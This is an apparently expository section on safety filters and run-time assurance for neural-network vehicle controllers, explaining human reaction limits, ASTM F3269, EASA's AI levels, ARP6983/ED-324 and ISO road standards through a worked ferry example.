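A person can act as the final check only if they have time to notice the advice, assess it and respond before the last safe moment to act. The car approaching a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop under full braking. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to take over travels another 27 m first, so the warning must come at least 37 m from the wall. The switching filter could wait until the car was 11 m away. At 30 m/s, the driver needs the warning about 171 m from the wall.

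| Decision | Time available | Can a person check the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Next command to a car or drone | A second or less | No |
| Avoiding a mid-air collision | 15 to 35 seconds | Only enough time for a practised response |
| Diagnosing a cockpit fault | Seconds to many minutes | Often, if the source is easy to consult |
| Routing flights around a storm | Hours | Yes |
| Planning a rover's next drive | As long as the rover can stay parked | Yes, with simulation and new images |

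A long warning time makes it possible to check a suggestion but does not guarantee that anyone will. A dispatcher with two hours to review 400 suggestions has 18 seconds for each, about as long as a crew has when facing a collision.

Designers can also divide a task by how quickly its decisions must take effect. The ferry's network could advise the master on the best track before departure, when there is time to compare it with the chart and the tide. But if a rowing boat appears out of fog 30 m ahead while the ferry is moving at 5 m/s, the ferry reaches it in six seconds. By the time the master has read a recommended heading, looked for the boat and turned the wheel, it may be too late for a heavy ferry to turn or stop. A filter or another automatic system has to act first in that case.

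## What standards and regulators require

Before a ferry with a learned controller can carry passengers, its builders have to convince an authority that it is safe enough. They often do this by following a standard, a document that describes a way of working agreed on by engineers and regulators. Standards show what authorities accept or may soon accept, but they are much weaker evidence that a safety filter works, because they record what a committee agreed on rather than the results of tests.

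Regulators can decline to accept a published standard. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts industry standards by notice. In November 2026, for example, it accepted a specification from the standards body ASTM as one way to comply with 65 sections of its rules for light aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. Manufacturers may propose another way.

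### The run-time assurance standard

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the aviation standard that deals most directly with safety filters. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit parts of crewed ones. It describes a five-part version of the Simplex architecture.

| Part | What it does | On the ferry | Must engineers assure it? |
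|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the vehicle | The neural network | No |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and backup use them | Rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Decides which part should be in control | Detects that the ferry is heading for shallow water | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle safe | Stops the ferry and holds position | Yes |
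| Switch | Connects one source of commands to the vehicle | Connects the network or the backup to the rudder | Yes |

To assure a part, engineers must produce enough evidence that they developed it with the necessary rigour. Aviation grades this rigour by level, and the highest, level A, applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that the four assured parts need the same level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If the network performs a function whose failure could be catastrophic, all four parts need level A.

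The complex function can be almost anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace development, including a neural network, a car component or a product whose source code is unavailable. The 2021 edition is also meant to let builders change this function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. That could be the standard's most valuable feature for builders who retrain a network every month.

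The input manager performs the most difficult function on a vehicle with learned perception. The monitor and the recovery function may not use unassured data directly, so the input manager first checks that each value is within a possible range. It then uses known models of behaviour to check independent measurements against each other. For example, the ferry's position should change about as fast as its measured speed implies.

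If the ferry used a second neural network to detect rowing boats, the input manager could reject a detection that jumped 200 m in a second, but it would have nothing to check if the network missed a boat. ASTM suggests combining several sensors, which helps only if one of them detects the boat.

### Thresholds, timing and coverage

The standard sets two limits on the vehicle's behaviour. If the vehicle crosses the outer limit, the run-time assurance has failed. When it crosses the inner limit, a trigger threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function. The vehicle may then return inside the threshold and give control back to the network, or continue safely between the two limits under the recovery function.

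To place the threshold, designers must add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to detect the problem, choose a recovery function, start it, switch to it and complete the manoeuvre. Suppose the car approaching a wall at a steady 10 m/s has a sensor delay of 0.1 s, takes another 0.1 s to detect the danger and switch, and has brakes that then take 0.2 s to work. It travels 4 m in that time, so the threshold must be 14 m from the wall instead of 10 m. The requirement sets no maximum delay, but a slower system needs an earlier threshold.

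Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle has both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it:

coverage = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor works. ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what they share. Suppose the ferry can hold position in winds up to 12 m/s and anchor safely in winds up to 18 m/s, but its monitor works only up to 15 m/s because waves hide small boats from the radar. Coverage then ends at 15 m/s, and the builders are not allowed to use the system in stronger winds.

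Under the formula, a place counts as covered even if the monitor detects only shallow water there and the recovery function avoids only other vessels, so the ferry could still run aground. Elsewhere the standard requires the monitor to select a "suitable" recovery function, and Nagarajan and colleagues include that condition in their description of coverage. A careful designer would therefore check each monitor and recovery function as a pair.

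ASTM addresses some of the problems that make filters harmful only in its recommendations. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for best practices. Designers shall detect failures in the assured parts and prevent harmful jumps when control switches. They should keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent frequent switching, and avoid using run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well. A filter that intervened too often could therefore meet the requirements, but a regulator could still reject it after assessing the whole aircraft.

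The standard also fits switching filters better than correcting ones, because the switch must always take commands from exactly one source. An engineer could treat a control barrier function as a recovery function that outputs a corrected command. But a recovery function may use only assured data, so the network's request would first have to pass through the input manager. ASTM expects users to adapt the architecture, and an applicant with a correcting filter would have to get the regulator to agree to this kind of change.

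### The machine-learning autopilot example

One of the standard's appendices applies the architecture to an autopilot based on machine learning. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the example as it stood while ASTM was still voting on the edition. An FAA software specialist contributed it. The autopilot keeps learning in flight to improve how it flies, and the run-time assurance gives the pilot two layers of protection:

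1. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor gives control to an assured recovery function.
2. The pilot is a second backup, who can disengage the autopilot or simply take the controls.

Using the pilot as a second layer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the standard, which requires recovery functions to be assured. In its example of a ground-collision system, the standard treats the pilot as the unassured function because a pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. ASTM notes there that a pilot's licence is some evidence of competence but does not fully address the ways people fail. The pilot is a useful extra layer if the recovery function alone makes the aircraft safe enough. Records of pilots' responses to collision warnings suggest that the case for relying on the pilot is much weaker when safety depends on the pilot reacting in time.

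In another example, from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone flies over unpopulated land, and the run-time assurance ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. The filter only has to keep the drone from flying over people, so the recovery function can be much simpler than one that must also save the drone.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it leaves to people. Its *Concept Paper*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, defines Levels 1 to 3. A summary by EASA (2026) also includes a Level 0.

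| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to people | Possible use on the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without supporting a decision | All of it | Sorts radar recordings after a crossing |
| 1A and 1B | Supports a person's perception or choice of action | The person decides and carries out every action | Recommends a heading |
| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions | The person oversees everything and can override at any time | Steers while the master watches |
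| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | A person safeguards it by monitoring remotely | Steers with nobody on the bridge but someone ashore |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None during operation | Crosses the harbour unsupervised |

A safety filter does not change a system's level, because the scale measures how authority is divided between AI and people. A network with no human supervision is at Level 3B whether or not verified software can overrule it. The level therefore indicates whether a master keeps the final say, but gives little information about how much authority a filter takes from the network.

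EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. At first, it will not accept networks trained on labelled examples for components that need level A or B. It will accept networks trained on unlabelled data only for components at level D. The second issue of the paper leaves reinforcement learning for later.

Another EASA restriction may conflict with the idea of run-time assurance. In conventional aircraft, designers can sometimes develop one item to a lower assurance level if an independent item protects against its failures. EASA says "no assurance level reduction should be performed" for items inside a machine-learning constituent. Read literally, this prevents an applicant from using a filter to justify a lower level for the network. A controller whose failure could be catastrophic would then need level A, which EASA does not yet accept for a learned component. Under ASTM's approach,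 the same network would need no assurance level if the four parts around it reached level A.

The difference may be smaller in practice. EASA's framework has a separate block for reducing the risk that remains when engineers cannot fully explain a network, and a filter might count toward that. EASA also says it will revisit the limits as it gains experience.

The levels are not yet part of a binding rule. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards applying the EU's AI Act in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation.

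In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). These additions are still only proposed guidance, but they are the part of the framework most relevant to a learned controller under a safety filter.

EASA's most useful idea for advisory roles is that the evidence required should depend on how much people rely on the output. In its 2026 summary, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification. EASA also warns in the summary that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. By that standard, a master who approves every heading out of habit would not count as an independent check.

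### The unfinished standard for learned components

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are also writing a joint aviation standard for developing the learned component itself, called ARP6983 / ED-324. Its main idea is learning assurance, which means checking the training data, the training process and the trained model instead of tracing requirements into lines of code.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, set June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard of the same name. By then, the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's working group web page, *WG-114*, described it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

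Most of the learned controllers that researchers have tested with safety filters would fall outside the standard's first edition. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not allow the model to change in service. For aircraft, it applies only up to level C, so an applicant cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition, and its analysis of what that would require is due in June 2027.

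ASTM's autopilot, which learns in flight, fails two of the new standard's conditions, but ASTM can include it because a recovery function takes over when it misbehaves. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

The committee argues that the narrow scope guards against the uncertainties of new technology. The scope still allows an obvious first use for learned components in the cockpit. A trained planner at level C could propose a route to a conventional autopilot at level A, much as Sha's complex flight guidance system does. The autopilot would need its own checks, because the draft standard covers how engineers develop the planner, not what happens when the planner is wrong.

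For air traffic software, the draft standard goes one grade beyond EASA's initial limits, so a developer could follow it and still have an application that EASA would not accept.

### Road vehicles, machinery and ships

Standards for cars and machines treat safety filters as part of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on the control system working correctly. Hess and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in the road standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 also covers a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a working detector that misses a cyclist. Many failures of learned components are of this second kind.

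Two newer documents apply these ideas to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds a framework for road vehicles. According to Hess and colleagues, both favour a design much like Simplex, in which a monitor checks the safety conditions and a backup system can replace the learned component's command.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires logic that supervises the AI and keeps it within set limits, and the backup may be a function without AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes mathematically based methods as promising for defining limits that a system can enforce while it runs. A proved safe set fits that description well. According to Hess and colleagues, however, neither document explains how a particular kind of filter would satisfy an assessor.

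The monitor in these documents also has a broader role than most safety filters, because it should detect when conditions differ from those the developers assumed. A filter checks whether the next command could take the vehicle out of its safe set. If a ferry whose network was trained only in clear weather enters fog on an empty stretch of water, the filter would not intervene because the ferry can still stop safely, but a monitor for the operational design domain should already have reacted.

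According to Hess and colleagues, the EU's 2022 approval rules for automated driving systems and two ISO road standards require a vehicle to detect when it approaches or leaves its operational design domain. It must then start a controlled fallback that aims for a minimal risk condition, usually through a planned manoeuvre such as pulling over. A Cruise robotaxi with this kind of fallback dragged a pedestrian while carrying it out. How well the requirement protects people therefore depends on the vehicle's information about which manoeuvre is safe.

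A binding EU regulation, adopted in 2023, covers machinery. Machinery also has a separate set of functional-safety standards built on the same general standard, IEC 61508. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods (mathematical specification and proof), especially where the safety function must be very reliable.

Rules for autonomous ships are further behind. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2025 timetable, a voluntary code comes first, and a mandatory one takes effect in January 2032. A ferry that never leaves its harbour would still mainly have to satisfy national rules.

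### What a filter adds to a safety case

All the functional-safety standards require developers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues connect this requirement with safety filters by expressing the rate of harm as a product of four factors. The developer has to keep this rate below an acceptance criterion, which usually comes from a standard or regulator.

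Suppose the ferry's network behaves hazardously once in 100 hours. This leads to a critical event one time in ten, and half of all uncontrolled critical events cause severe harm. With no filter and no other way to regain control, the ferry would cause severe harm once in 2,000 hours. If the authority accepts severe harm once in ten million hours, the filter may lose control in at most one in 5,000 critical events.

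In standards language, a filter increases controllability, the system's ability to stop hazardous behaviour from causing harm. Hess and colleagues argue that in the ideal case it reduces the probability of losing control of a critical event to zero. The product of probabilities would then also be zero, so the ferry would meet any acceptance criterion and the quality of its network would not affect safety.

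Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, because real systems do not fully meet the proof's assumptions. Even the safe set is often an estimate from noisy measurements, so engineers know its boundary only with some probability.

The proof is still useful because it rules out any loss of control while its assumptions hold. For the ferry, engineers must still show that the chance of an assumption failing during a critical event and the vehicle then losing control is at most one in 5,000. Showing this by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 15,000 independent critical events without a loss of control. A simulator could produce that many quickly, but its fog, sensor errors and hidden boats would have to be as troublesome as real ones.

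Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce the amount of testing, since one proof can cover a whole class of similar situations. They also warn that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller, so the saving is uncertain. Nobody has yet measured how this effort compares with that of the established process.

Whether certifying the set saves money probably depends on how often builders retrain the network. If certification costs as much as validating one version of the controller, builders who never retrain save nothing. Those who retrain every month could start saving with the second version, but only if the authority accepts each new network without another full validation. ASTM's standard is meant to make that possible, but EASA's 2024 limits on learned components largely prevent it.
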